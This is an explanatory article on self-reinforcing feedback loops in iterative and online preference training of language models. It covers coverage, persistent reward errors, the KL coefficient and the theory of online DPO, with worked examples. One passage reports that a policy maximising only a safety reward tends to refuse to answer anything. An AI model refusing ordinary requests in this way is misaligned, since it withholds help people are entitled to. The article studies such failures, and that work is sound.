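# Self-reinforcing feedback loops in online and iterative preference collection

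## What happens in a round of preference collection

Preference collection is the part of language-model training in which people or other AI models pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers use the picks to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. This usually follows pretraining on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Comparing two options is easier than scoring each one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people judging one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

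In iterative and online methods, the model being trained generates the answers to be labeled. Developers label a batch of its answers, train on the labels, then sample fresh answers from the updated model and label those. This feedback loop can help or hurt the model. If the model has picked up a bad habit, the next labeler can see it and mark it down. But an answer that the model has stopped producing gets no label, however good it might have been.

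The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is a fixed starting model, usually a supervised fine-tuned one. A comparison is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which is preferred. The labeler may be a person, an AI judge, a reward model or the policy itself. A round is one cycle of sampling responses, labeling comparisons and updating the models.

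### One prompt, start to finish

Take the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and pretend that the reference policy has only three responses to it: a plain correct explanation, A, which it gives 70% of the time; a correct but jargon-filled one, B, at 29%; and a demonstration with a torch and a glass of milky water, C, at 1%. C is the best of the three. (The figures are illustrative, and a real model has an astronomical number of possible responses.)

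The developers sample two responses and get A and B. A labeler picks A. Another labeler might not have: when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, chose the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The standard description of a label is therefore a probability. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$. If two responses have hidden rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a labeler prefers the first is

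$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. Labelers then choose A over B 73% of the time, and would choose C over A 88% of the time if they ever saw the two together.

Next the developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, often a copy of the language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. This pushes the score of A above that of B. C is not in any of the comparisons, so the reward model can still score it, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of responses.

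Then comes the policy update. In the standard form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and the KL coefficient β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective has an exact solution,

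$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), with $Z(x)$ there to make the probabilities add up to one.

With the true rewards and β = 0.5, the update raises C from 1% to 42% of responses. With β = 1, the heavier penalty limits it to 8%. But the reward model has not been trained on any comparison that includes C. If it scores C at 0, the same as B, then at β = 0.5 the updated policy gives A about 95% of the time and C about 0.2%. The share of sampled pairs that include C falls from one in 50 to about one in 270.

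Real training only approximates this solution. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues still found a significant gap from the calculated optimum after two million sampled continuations, though more training largely closed it.

### The same round without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the two fitting steps. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

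$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the gap between two rewards. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

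The policy's implied reward for a response is β times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. In the example, A's probability rose from 70% to 95% and B's fell from 29% to 5%. With β = 0.5, the implied reward gap between them is 1, which matches the gap the labels supported.

DPO as first published trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Online DPO applies the same loss to comparisons between responses newly sampled from the current policy. One version is online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes the loss for online AI feedback in the same form as the DPO loss, with both responses drawn from the current model and a language model prompted to pick one. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025),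 which proposes a competing algorithm, objects that nobody had properly adapted losses of this type to data that changes during training. A response that the policy does not sample does not appear in this loss, just as C did not appear in the reward model's, so its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other responses.

### Whose responses get labels

Responses are on-policy if they come from the current policy and off-policy if they come from any other source, including the reference policy, an earlier policy or a different model. Practitioners often use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that with preference data it tends to mean that the responses come from the current family of models, so a batch from last month's checkpoint may qualify even though it is off-policy under the strict definition.

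Coverage is how well the sampled responses represent those whose relative quality a learner must know to find the best policy. Variety doesn't guarantee coverage. For example, a thousand different bad answers about the sky provide no useful coverage if C is missing. Theoretical work has partly established how much coverage a learner needs and when the current policy's own samples provide it.

### Why developers went back for more labels

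The simplest arrangement is to collect one dataset offline, before training starts. Christiano and colleagues tried this as an ablation with simulated labels, and it worked poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. This happened because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part.

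Ziegler and colleagues made the argument for language models. A reward model trained on the original model's samples has to score samples from a policy that may have changed a lot since then. They proposed to keep sampling from the current policy, label the samples and retrain. On two summarisation tasks, labelers preferred the model trained this way to one trained on an equally large offline dataset, by 64% to 36% and 65% to 35%. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for the first.) The methods performed about equally well on two tasks of continuing a story in a given style. I would not rely heavily on the summarisation margins, because in the same evaluation a model trained on 60,000 labels lost 40% to 60% to one trained on half as many, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

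Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their reward models at Anthropic grew less reliable at higher scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. A policy trained to score highly produces responses in that range, so labeling its output should fill the gap. The reward models also misjudged unfamiliar text, scoring a fluent, subtly wrong answer about US elections far above an honest "I don't know". Researchers had written the wrong answer by hand, and the reward models had trained only on model-generated text, which may explain the answer's high score.

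Using a plot in the Anthropic paper, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RLHF Workflow* that a trained policy's responses were on average more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as probable under that policy as under the initial model. This ratio is for whole responses, and a modest shift in probability at each word multiplies up to it over a few hundred words. An offline dataset can therefore miss these responses even if they don't look unusual.

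### Batches and continuous streams

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously while the policy trained, and they retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. A bug in any component broke the whole run, and by the time they identified a careless labeler, that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model. They recommended working in batches instead, which means labeling some samples, training the reward model, freezing it, training the policy, and then sampling again.

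Most of the large documented projects use iterative RLHF in the broad sense, with repeated rounds in which developers retrain the reward model on the latest policy's responses and optimise the policy against it. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks, mixing new comparisons with old ones. The mixture did better than the same amount of the oldest data alone. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes 14 weekly batches and over a million comparisons. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) took Meta's social-chat characters through 15 generations. Despite its title, *RLHF Workflow* belongs with online DPO, because its policy update is DPO and one reward model does the labeling throughout.

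### Where earlier outputs come back in

One round can shape the next through the responses, which the policy generates, and through the prompts. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose one of two replies and continued the conversation from there, so later prompts contained earlier outputs. Bai and colleagues also had a language model write 369,000 extra prompts for the reinforcement learning step. Nie and colleagues draw prompts from conversations with the deployed model, and a user who gives up on a dull character leaves no long conversation to sample. They counter this with quotas, such as a 3% cap on any one character's share. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a fixed set of prompts in every round, so earlier rounds cannot affect the prompts.

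Each round also requires choosing which responses to pair. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and had labelers compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Dong and colleagues sampled several responses per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and paired the best with the worst. Their reward model also supplied the label, so a response that it wrongly scored in the middle never entered a pair.

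The last way one round can affect the next is through the starting weights. Bai and colleagues train a new model in each round. Dong and colleagues save time by continuing from the previous round's policy, but keep the original reference policy. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the updated model becomes the base model for the next round.

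### Three effects to keep apart

Narrowed coverage means that successive policies sample from a shrinking part of the responses that matter, as when C fell from one pair in 50 to one in 270. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that RLHF tends to make a policy's output less varied, which limits the variety of the next batch. They partly countered this by deploying several snapshots of the policy at once.

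A preserved reward error is a wrong score that survives retraining. C's score of 0 survives because hardly anyone will see the pair that would contradict it. An error can also survive because the labels repeat it, in which case more labels from the same people will not fix it. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that ended up copying whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on one dataset and 98% on the other. The researchers had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. One explanation they offer is that the original model was accurate when it happened to copy, so the labels reinforced copying.

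Labels are concentrated when most of them cover what the policy already does. In the example, both responses are A in 49% of the first round's pairs and 89% of the second's. *Llama 2* reports a similar trend at scale, with the share of pairs that annotators found nearly equal rising dramatically over the batches. Meta attributes this to both responses having become good, but near-ties alone can't show whether the policy had also narrowed. These labels aren't necessarily wasted, since Bai and colleagues went back to collect more labels in order to capture fine distinctions between good answers.

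## Why some early errors are corrected and others persist

In the sky example, response C kept its mistakenly low score because the policy hardly ever produced it. A mistakenly high score is usually corrected sooner, because the policy produces the overrated response more often and labelers get more chances to mark it down.

### Plain, padded and careful

In this example, a prompt has three kinds of response. A plain response gives a short answer, a padded one adds three paragraphs of filler to the same answer, and a careful one checks the answer and explains it. Labelers are indifferent between plain and padded responses, so both have a true reward of 0. Careful responses have a true reward of 2, so they beat either of the others in 88% of comparisons. The reference policy gives plain responses 60% of the time, padded ones 30% and careful ones 10%. With the true rewards and β = 0.5, the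 policy update would raise the share of careful responses to 86%.

Now suppose the first round's labels were few and misleading by chance, and the reward model trained on them estimates rewards of 0 for plain, +1 for padded and −1 for careful. The update multiplies each reference probability by exp(estimate/β). At β = 0.5 the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 0.135, which gives weights of 0.6, 2.217 and 0.0135. Dividing by their total, 2.830, gives probabilities of 0.212, 0.783 and 0.005.

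The developers sample 1,000 independent pairs from this policy. About 332 of them (2 × 0.212 × 0.783 × 1,000) compare plain with padded. The reward model predicts that padded will win 73% of these, or 243. Labelers pick it about 166 times, which is more than eight standard deviations below the prediction, so retraining pulls padded's score back towards 0.

Only about 10 of the 1,000 pairs compare a careful response with another kind, whereas 180 would if the pairs had come from the reference policy. Those 10 labels do favor the right response, and a reward model with a separate score for each kind of response could learn a lot from them. But real projects spread their labels over many prompts. For this prompt, the developers would need about 35 times as many pairs to compare careful responses with the others as often as they now compare plain with padded ones.

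Correcting the score for padded also helps careful a little. With padded at 0 and careful still at −1, careful's share of the samples rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the number of useful pairs rises from about 10 to about 29. The loop can still find the underrated response, but slowly.

| Policy | Plain | Padded | Careful | Plain–padded pairs per 1,000 | Pairs per 1,000 with careful and another kind |
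|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 360 | 180 |
| First-round estimates, β = 0.5 | 21.2% | 78.3% | 0.5% | 332 | 10 |
| Padded corrected, β = 0.5 | 65.7% | 32.8% | 1.5% | 431 | 29 |
| True rewards, β = 0.5 | 9.4% | 4.7% | 85.8% | 9 | 243 |
| First-round estimates, β = 0.1 | 0.01% | 99.99% | practically 0 | 0.2 | practically 0 |

### Why underrating lasts longer than overrating

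Psychologists and organisation theorists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. A learner who returns to options that seem good and avoids options that seem bad will correct overestimates but keep underestimates. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the effect occurs even if a low estimate only leads the learner to sample an option less, not to avoid it completely. This applies to a language model, whose probabilities shrink but never reach exactly zero.

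In his simplest example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. Although the true mean is 0, the learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. A learner whose first two draws average +1 finishes at 1/6 on average, because ten new draws dilute the lucky start. A learner who starts at −1 gets only one new draw and finishes at −2/3 on average. The bias comes entirely from the choice of how much to sample, not from bad reasoning.

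Allowing for sample size when updating beliefs only partly helps. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners, who do this, have beliefs that are right on average, but most of their beliefs still end up too low when payoffs are normally distributed. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove a related result under general conditions in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. In their example, a clinical trial tests promising treatments on more patients, and the average observed effect of each treatment would understate its true effect.

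These results support the direction of the effect in preference collection but not its size. Denrell's learner averages numerical payoffs from one option, whereas a reward model learns from differences between responses and generalises from one response to another. That generalisation could raise an underrated response's score or lower it further. Sampling can also be much more uneven in preference collection. Denrell's learner takes ten times as many new draws after a good start as after a bad one, while the policy at β = 0.5 gives the padded response about 160 times as often as the careful one.

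The errors that persist are also hard to notice. Once the padded response's score is back at 0, the reward model correctly predicts the labels for 97% of the pairs the policy generates. A developer who checked its accuracy on fresh samples would find little wrong, even though the best response makes up 1.5% of the policy's output instead of 86%.

One group of algorithms exploits the asymmetry by deliberately overestimating the reward of uncertain responses. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains that these algorithms add a bonus to the estimated reward so that the policy tries such responses. If a response turns out to be worse than estimated, the new labels will lower its score. Ordinary online methods rely on the policy's own randomness to find new responses, which the paper calls passive exploration.

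### When β is small, overrating can last too

At β = 0.1 in the same example, padded's multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and padded responses make up 99.99% of the samples. Only about one pair in 5,500 compares two different kinds of response. A batch of 1,000 pairs has an 83% chance of containing no such comparison, and a single one would provide little evidence because labelers are split evenly between plain and padded. The overrating persists even though labelers see many padded responses, because they almost always compare them with each other, which doesn't show whether padding is worth having.

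The outlook is far worse for careful responses, which are compared with another kind of response in only about one pair in 730 million. Even correcting the score for padded responses by hand would raise that rate to only about one in 100,000.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β, so 0.1 is not an extreme setting. But the example assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the reward gap has a particular size. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

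A small β makes errors in the reward both more harmful and harder to find. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy that only maximises a safety reward tends to refuse to answer anything. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy keeps the policy producing some ordinary answers, and labelers need those answers to show that the reward overrates refusals.

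This kind of failure can occur without a bad first estimate. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for online DPO with two responses, whose true rewards are 1 and ½. They choose a reference policy that gives the better response with a tiny probability, ε = exp(−c/β), where c is at most 1/8. Each round samples one pair, and with probability at least 1 − 2ε both responses are the worse one. The DPO loss on two identical responses is log 2 under any policy, so the pair contains no information and the policy can stay unchanged. With constant probability, every policy produced in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value of the penalised objective.

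That bound falls from about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 to about 6 at β = 0.05. It is also a worst case. Xie and colleagues tailor the reference policy to β, so that at β = 0.01 the better response starts with a probability of roughly one in 270,000. They also assume that when several policies fit the data equally well, training picks the one that hasn't moved. The proof shows that online DPO can fail in this way even with no misleading labels, but not how often a real model's best responses start out that rare.

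### Luck in the first round

Suppose the first-round errors had been the same size but reversed, with careful at +1 and padded at −1. At β = 0.5, the policy would then give careful 54% of the time, and about 497 of the next 1,000 pairs would compare it with something else. Labelers would quickly push its score up towards 2. Padded would stay underrated for longer, but this would hardly matter because padded isn't worth finding. With the same labelers, reference policy and β, reversing the errors would lead to a nearly optimal policy instead of a long detour.

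A larger first batch reduces the effect of this kind of luck. If only one comparison includes "careful", it loses that comparison 12% of the time, and the reward model starts with a low estimate of it. With 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, about 180 would include "careful" and labelers would pick it in about 159 of them, so chance alone would practically never produce an estimate of −1. A larger first sample also reduces the bias in Denrell's formula, from −0.141 to about −0.025 if the learner starts with 20 draws instead of 2 and otherwise follows the same rule.

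Later batches matter too. At β = 0.5, a round of 100 pairs has a 38% chance of containing no comparison between careful and another kind of response. If developers retrain after every such round, they will often update the policy without any new evidence about careful, the response that matters most.

Kim and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that when each batch is large enough given the starting policy's coverage, every update of online DPO improves the policy's coverage. This makes the next batch more informative, and the error keeps shrinking. Below that batch size, their guarantee doesn't apply. They suggest collecting more labels early, while coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the aim is precision. I find the case for a large first batch persuasive, since it is the only batch that no earlier error in the loop has distorted.

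### Three reasons an error can persist

The policy may almost never sample the response, as with "careful" at β = 0.1. More labels on the same policy's responses are then close to useless, because the developers would need hundreds of millions of pairs to get one relevant comparison. They need to get the response from another source, for example by drawing one response in each pair from the reference policy.

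An early error may persist because the reward model can't represent the correct scores. Suppose it can't distinguish padded responses from careful ones, because both are long, and so gives them the same score. Every update then raises or lowers the probability of both together, and the policy keeps producing three padded responses for each careful one. When labelers compare these long responses with plain ones, they prefer the long response about 60% of the time (50% when it is padded and 88% when it is careful). The shared score settles at about 0.39, which is too high for padded responses and much too low for careful ones. At β = 0.5, the policy gives careful responses 15% of the time. Collecting more pairs would make the estimate of the shared score more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

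An early error can also persist because the labels are wrong. If hurried labelers prefer padded responses to plain ones 73% of the time, +1 is the score that fits their choices. The 332 comparisons that corrected the overrating in the original example would then confirm it.

Kim and colleagues address only the first of these problems. They assume that labels follow the true preferences, and note that otherwise the policy will converge to the labeler's preferences. They also assume that their class of policies includes the best one, and say that their bounds would otherwise need an extra error term. Their result is therefore good evidence that on-policy sampling can repair its own gaps in coverage when batches are large enough, but it gives no reason to expect that more rounds will fix a biased labeler or a model that can't distinguish two kinds of response.

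The three causes are hard to tell apart using only the loop's own data, because in each case the reward model fits the incoming labels about as well as it can. A batch of careful responses from another source would help distinguish them. If their scores rise after retraining and stay high, the problem was sampling. If labelers prefer them but the reward model still can't fit those labels, the problem is probably its capacity. If labelers mark them down and a slower, better-informed check disagrees, the problem is the labels.

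### Equally good answers and the update rule

Wrong scores caused the concentration described so far, but a policy can also concentrate when every score is right, depending on the update rule. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) consider problems where an answer is either correct or incorrect, and study what happens to two correct answers, a and b, that differ only in how often the model gives them.

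One of the methods they analyse is STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, in which a model generates solutions, keeps those that reach the correct answer and fine-tunes on them. In their equations, with no bonus for variety, the probabilities change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{p_a - p_b}{\rho},$$

where ρ is the total probability of all correct answers. If a starts ahead, the right-hand side is positive and the lead grows, which makes the right-hand side larger still. Starting from a 60:40 split between two correct answers and no incorrect ones, the equation gives about 84:16 after three units of training time and 96:4 after five. Nothing about a is better than b. It was more common at the start, so the model practised it more.

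For DPO they obtain

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = g(\log p_a) - g(\log p_b),$$

where g is a decreasing function. The rarer of two correct answers now gets the stronger push, and the ratio moves towards 1:1. This follows from the shape of the DPO loss, whose gradient weakens as a preferred response becomes more probable. Training puts less effort into an answer that is already common.

They also analyse GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. GRPO reinforces equally correct answers equally, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same on average. But each update uses a finite batch, and random differences between batches make the ratio drift. If nothing corrects this drift, one answer can nearly disappear. The ratio drifts faster with smaller batches. Noise can also upset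 the balance between answers under DPO and leave a few dominant.

I would treat the contrast between STaR and DPO as specific to these equations. If developers ran STaR's fine-tuning step to completion on a very large sample, the model would reproduce the proportions in that sample, so a 60:40 split would stay at 60:40. The growing lead depends on how Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model partial training. Their DPO equation also uses one reference level for all answers, whereas under the standard objective equally good answers return to their ratio in the reference policy. This is why the plain and padded answers in the example end up at 2:1 once both scores are right. The direction of the feedback probably does carry over, because DPO's loss favours the rarer success and imitating one's own successes does not.

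DPO loses much of this protection if each round penalises departures from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference policy. Kim and colleagues show that the multipliers then compound. After K rounds with the same rewards, the policy is proportional to the reference probability times exp(K × reward/β), the same as after a single round at β/K. Five rounds at β = 0.5 with the first-round estimates would therefore produce the β = 0.1 policy, which gives padded a probability of 99.99%, unless new labels corrected the scores along the way. Updating the reference each round concentrates the policy even when the scores are correct. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a fixed reference at β = 0.5 keeps their ratio at about 1.2 to 1. After 20 rounds of updating the reference, the ratio is about 55 to 1.

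Xiong and colleagues keep the original reference policy throughout for a related reason. They observe that updating it each round resembles classic policy-gradient training, which maximises the reward without any penalty. For methods that train directly on reward scores, Kim and colleagues propose an alternative for developers who want to penalise departures from the latest policy. They subtract the reward already reflected in the policy, so each round applies only the remainder.

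## When sampling from the current policy is enough

In the padded-and-careful example, a few misleading labels hid the best response for several rounds. The same feedback loop can also speed up learning. Kim and colleagues prove that when batches are large enough to keep improving coverage, online DPO converges quickly without an added exploration mechanism. Their proof starts with a measure of how useful a policy's samples are.

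### Coverage as a ratio of variances

Kim and colleagues describe each response by a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$, and study policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big).$$

Training adjusts only the weights θ, which are 0 for the reference policy. The target policy maximises the penalised objective, and its weights θ* are at most a distance R from 0. Since the target policy multiplies reference probabilities by exp(reward/β), $\theta^{*\top}\phi$ is the reward divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt. Halving β therefore doubles the distance training must move the weights.

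The feature covariance of a policy is

$$\mathbb{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi - \bar\phi)(\phi - \bar\phi)^\top\big],$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses to the prompt. It measures how much those responses differ from one another, and in which features. This matters because a comparison is informative only about features on which the two responses differ.

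The coverage of the target π* by a sampling policy π is the smallest number C for which $\mathbb{V}(\pi^*) \preceq C\,\mathbb{V}(\pi)$. This means that for every weighted combination of features, the variance under the target is at most C times the variance under π. A smaller C means better coverage.

In the earlier example, the feature that matters is whether a response is careful. If a policy gives careful responses with probability p, the variance of that feature is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.09 for the reference policy and 0.12 for the target at β = 0.5, so C is 1.35. For the policy misled by its first batch, which gives careful responses 0.5% of the time, C is about 26. C drops to about 8 after labelers correct the score for padding.

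### From one batch to the next

Suppose the current policy's weights are within a distance r of the target's. Let C(r) be the worst coverage of any policy within that distance. Kim and colleagues prove that after training on n fresh pairs, the new weights are, with high probability, within a distance r′ of the target, where

$$r'^2 = \frac{A \cdot C(r)}{n}$$

and A stands for everything else in the bound, including a logarithmic factor. A large enough batch makes r′ smaller than r. Policies closer to the target have better worst-case coverage, so C(r′) is smaller than C(r), and a batch of the same size then brings the policy closer still.

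The paper's crude upper bound on C(r) is e²ʳ. The table uses this bound to show how the distance shrinks from R = 3 when each round has 200A pairs. The last column applies the same error formula to a learner that uses all its labels on the initial policy's responses.

| Round | Distance bound, current policy's samples | Coverage bound for the next batch | Distance bound, initial policy's samples |
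|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 403 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 17 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 0.64 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first three rounds. After that the distance settles near 0.08, because the algorithm trains only on the newest batch and the size of that batch limits its precision. Further rounds of the same size don't help, but a larger final batch would. If each round had only 40A pairs, the first update would give a bound of 3.2, which is larger than the starting distance, so the argument would fail at the first step.

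The formula also explains why Kim and colleagues recommend large batches at the beginning and the end. The number of pairs needed to cut the distance by a fixed factor is proportional to C(r)/r². With the crude bound, this ratio is 45 at r = 3, 7 at r = 1 and 122 at r = 0.1. If coverage worsens fast enough with distance, the total number of labels is roughly the size of the first and last batches combined.

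### What it costs to keep using the initial policy

Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the offline learner's slowness isn't just a weakness of the formula. They consider one prompt with d possible responses, a target that gives them all similar probabilities, and a reference policy that makes some of them exponentially rare. Any method that learns only from pairs sampled from this reference policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the target, where C is now the worst coverage within the distance R.

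Online DPO needs about R²/ε² or C × ln(R/ε) units, whichever is larger, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. The 1/ε² term remains but no longer multiplies coverage, C. The paper's introduction omits this term and gives the total as coverage times ln(1/ε). With C = 403 and R = 3, reaching ε = 0.1 takes about 40,000 units offline and 1,400 online. Reaching ε = 0.01 takes about 4 million offline and 90,000 online. At that point the offline learner needs C/R², or about 45, times as many units, and this ratio stays the same as ε shrinks further. The reduction is large, but the paper's phrase "exponential separation" applies only to the term that depends on coverage.

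The lower bound applies to sampling from a poor initial policy, not to fixed datasets in general. Kim and colleagues note that if another model wrote the responses, the relevant coverage is that model's.

Offline DPO also has no performance guarantee when coverage is missing altogether, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data*. Suppose the sky example includes an absurd response D that the reference policy never gives, and the dataset compares only A with B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy that gives D 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% correctly between A and B has the same loss as a policy with the same ratio of A to B that never gives D.

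Standard RLHF rules this policy out because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, and the penalty for giving D would be infinite. In Song and colleagues' version of RLHF, the preference dataset is fixed and the policy generates new responses only during optimisation, so some of the advantage of on-policy sampling needs no new labels. Online DPO corrects the error through new labels. In a real model, D would be extremely rare under the reference policy rather than impossible, and if the updated policy started to produce it, the next labelers would reject it.

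Song and colleagues prove that RLHF needs the reference policy to cover only policies within a given KL divergence, not all possible policies. Even this condition can be hard to satisfy, because a KL limit of 1 allows the trained policy to give some response 10% of the time even if that response was about 22,000 times rarer under the reference policy.

### Experiments with language models

Kim and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy DPO on two tasks. In one, summarising Reddit posts, they started from the small open model Pythia-1.4B and had a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model label two responses per prompt. They ran five on-policy rounds and, as a control, trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs. Over five repetitions, on-policy training produced significantly higher win rates and reward scores. The off-policy runs levelled off early and in some cases got worse after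 the first epoch.

The chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, another reward model as labeler and β = 0.05. It measured the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model. The starting model scored 31.97%. Three successive on-policy rounds raised this to 39.83%, 43.16% and 45.44%, while three epochs of off-policy DPO reached 41.26%. Without the length correction, on-policy DPO overtook the off-policy result only in the third round (43.54% against 41.18%).

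This is good evidence that new samples help when a reward model labels them. It is weaker evidence for the proposed reason, because the experiments measured win rates, not coverage. An on-policy learner also gets new labels on new responses each round, while the control reuses its first batch. A control that received as many new labels, but on responses from the initial policy, would separate these effects. The off-policy model scored slightly higher on some other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA (57.16 against 55.54), which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

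The chat results also include a test of penalising departures from the previous round's policy, which compounds the multipliers. REBEL, which uses this penalty and fits reward differences directly, rose from 40.84% to 43.81% over three rounds, then fell to 42.90% by the fifth. The corrected version, which subtracts the reward already reflected in the policy, kept improving and reached 44.07%. The direction of the difference fits the theory, but the final gap is just over one percentage point and the results table has no error bars.

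### How far the assumptions reach

The crude bound on initial coverage, e²ᴿ, is about 403 at R = 3 and about 22,000 at R = 5, but actual coverage may be far better. Suppose a policy can change only its share of careful responses. With a reward advantage of 2 and β = 0.5, the reference policy is at a distance of 4 from the target, so the crude bound is 2,981. The worst coverage of any policy within that distance is about 40, for a policy that overshoots the target and gives careful responses 99.7% of the time. The reference policy's own coverage is 1.35, as calculated earlier.

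The other constants are also large. With R = 3, β = 1/3, ten features and 95% confidence, A is at least 70 million. With the crude coverage bound, the required batch is then more than ten billion pairs. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to choose a batch size, though it does describe how errors shrink from round to round.

One assumption, that every combination of features keeps some variance under the target policy, limits how concentrated the target can be. The required batch size grows in inverse proportion to the smallest such variance. In the two-response example that Xie and colleagues constructed, at β = 0.05, the target gives the better response 99.94% of the time, so almost every pair sampled from a policy near it contains two copies of the same response. The low variance alone makes the required batch about 450 times as large as it would be for a target that gives each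 response half the time.

Ordinary batches are also too small in Xie and colleagues' example. At β = 0.01, the policy initially produces the better response about once in 270,000 samples, so a batch of 1,000 pairs has a 0.7% chance of including it. A single comparison would be weak evidence that it is better, because with a reward advantage of ½ it wins only 62% of the time. Estimating that advantage with a standard error of ¼ takes about 68 comparisons between the two responses, and developers would need to sample about 9 million pairs to get them.

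Kim and colleagues accept that both online and offline learners need roughly as many samples as the coverage number before learning can start. The results are compatible because their theorem applies above this threshold and the two-response example applies below it.

They also assume that a fixed set of features can express the target and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A language model's features change as it trains, so the proof covers a simpler learner than the ones in their experiments. The Bradley-Terry assumption may matter less for the general idea, since related guarantees exist for preferences that don't come from a single reward, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

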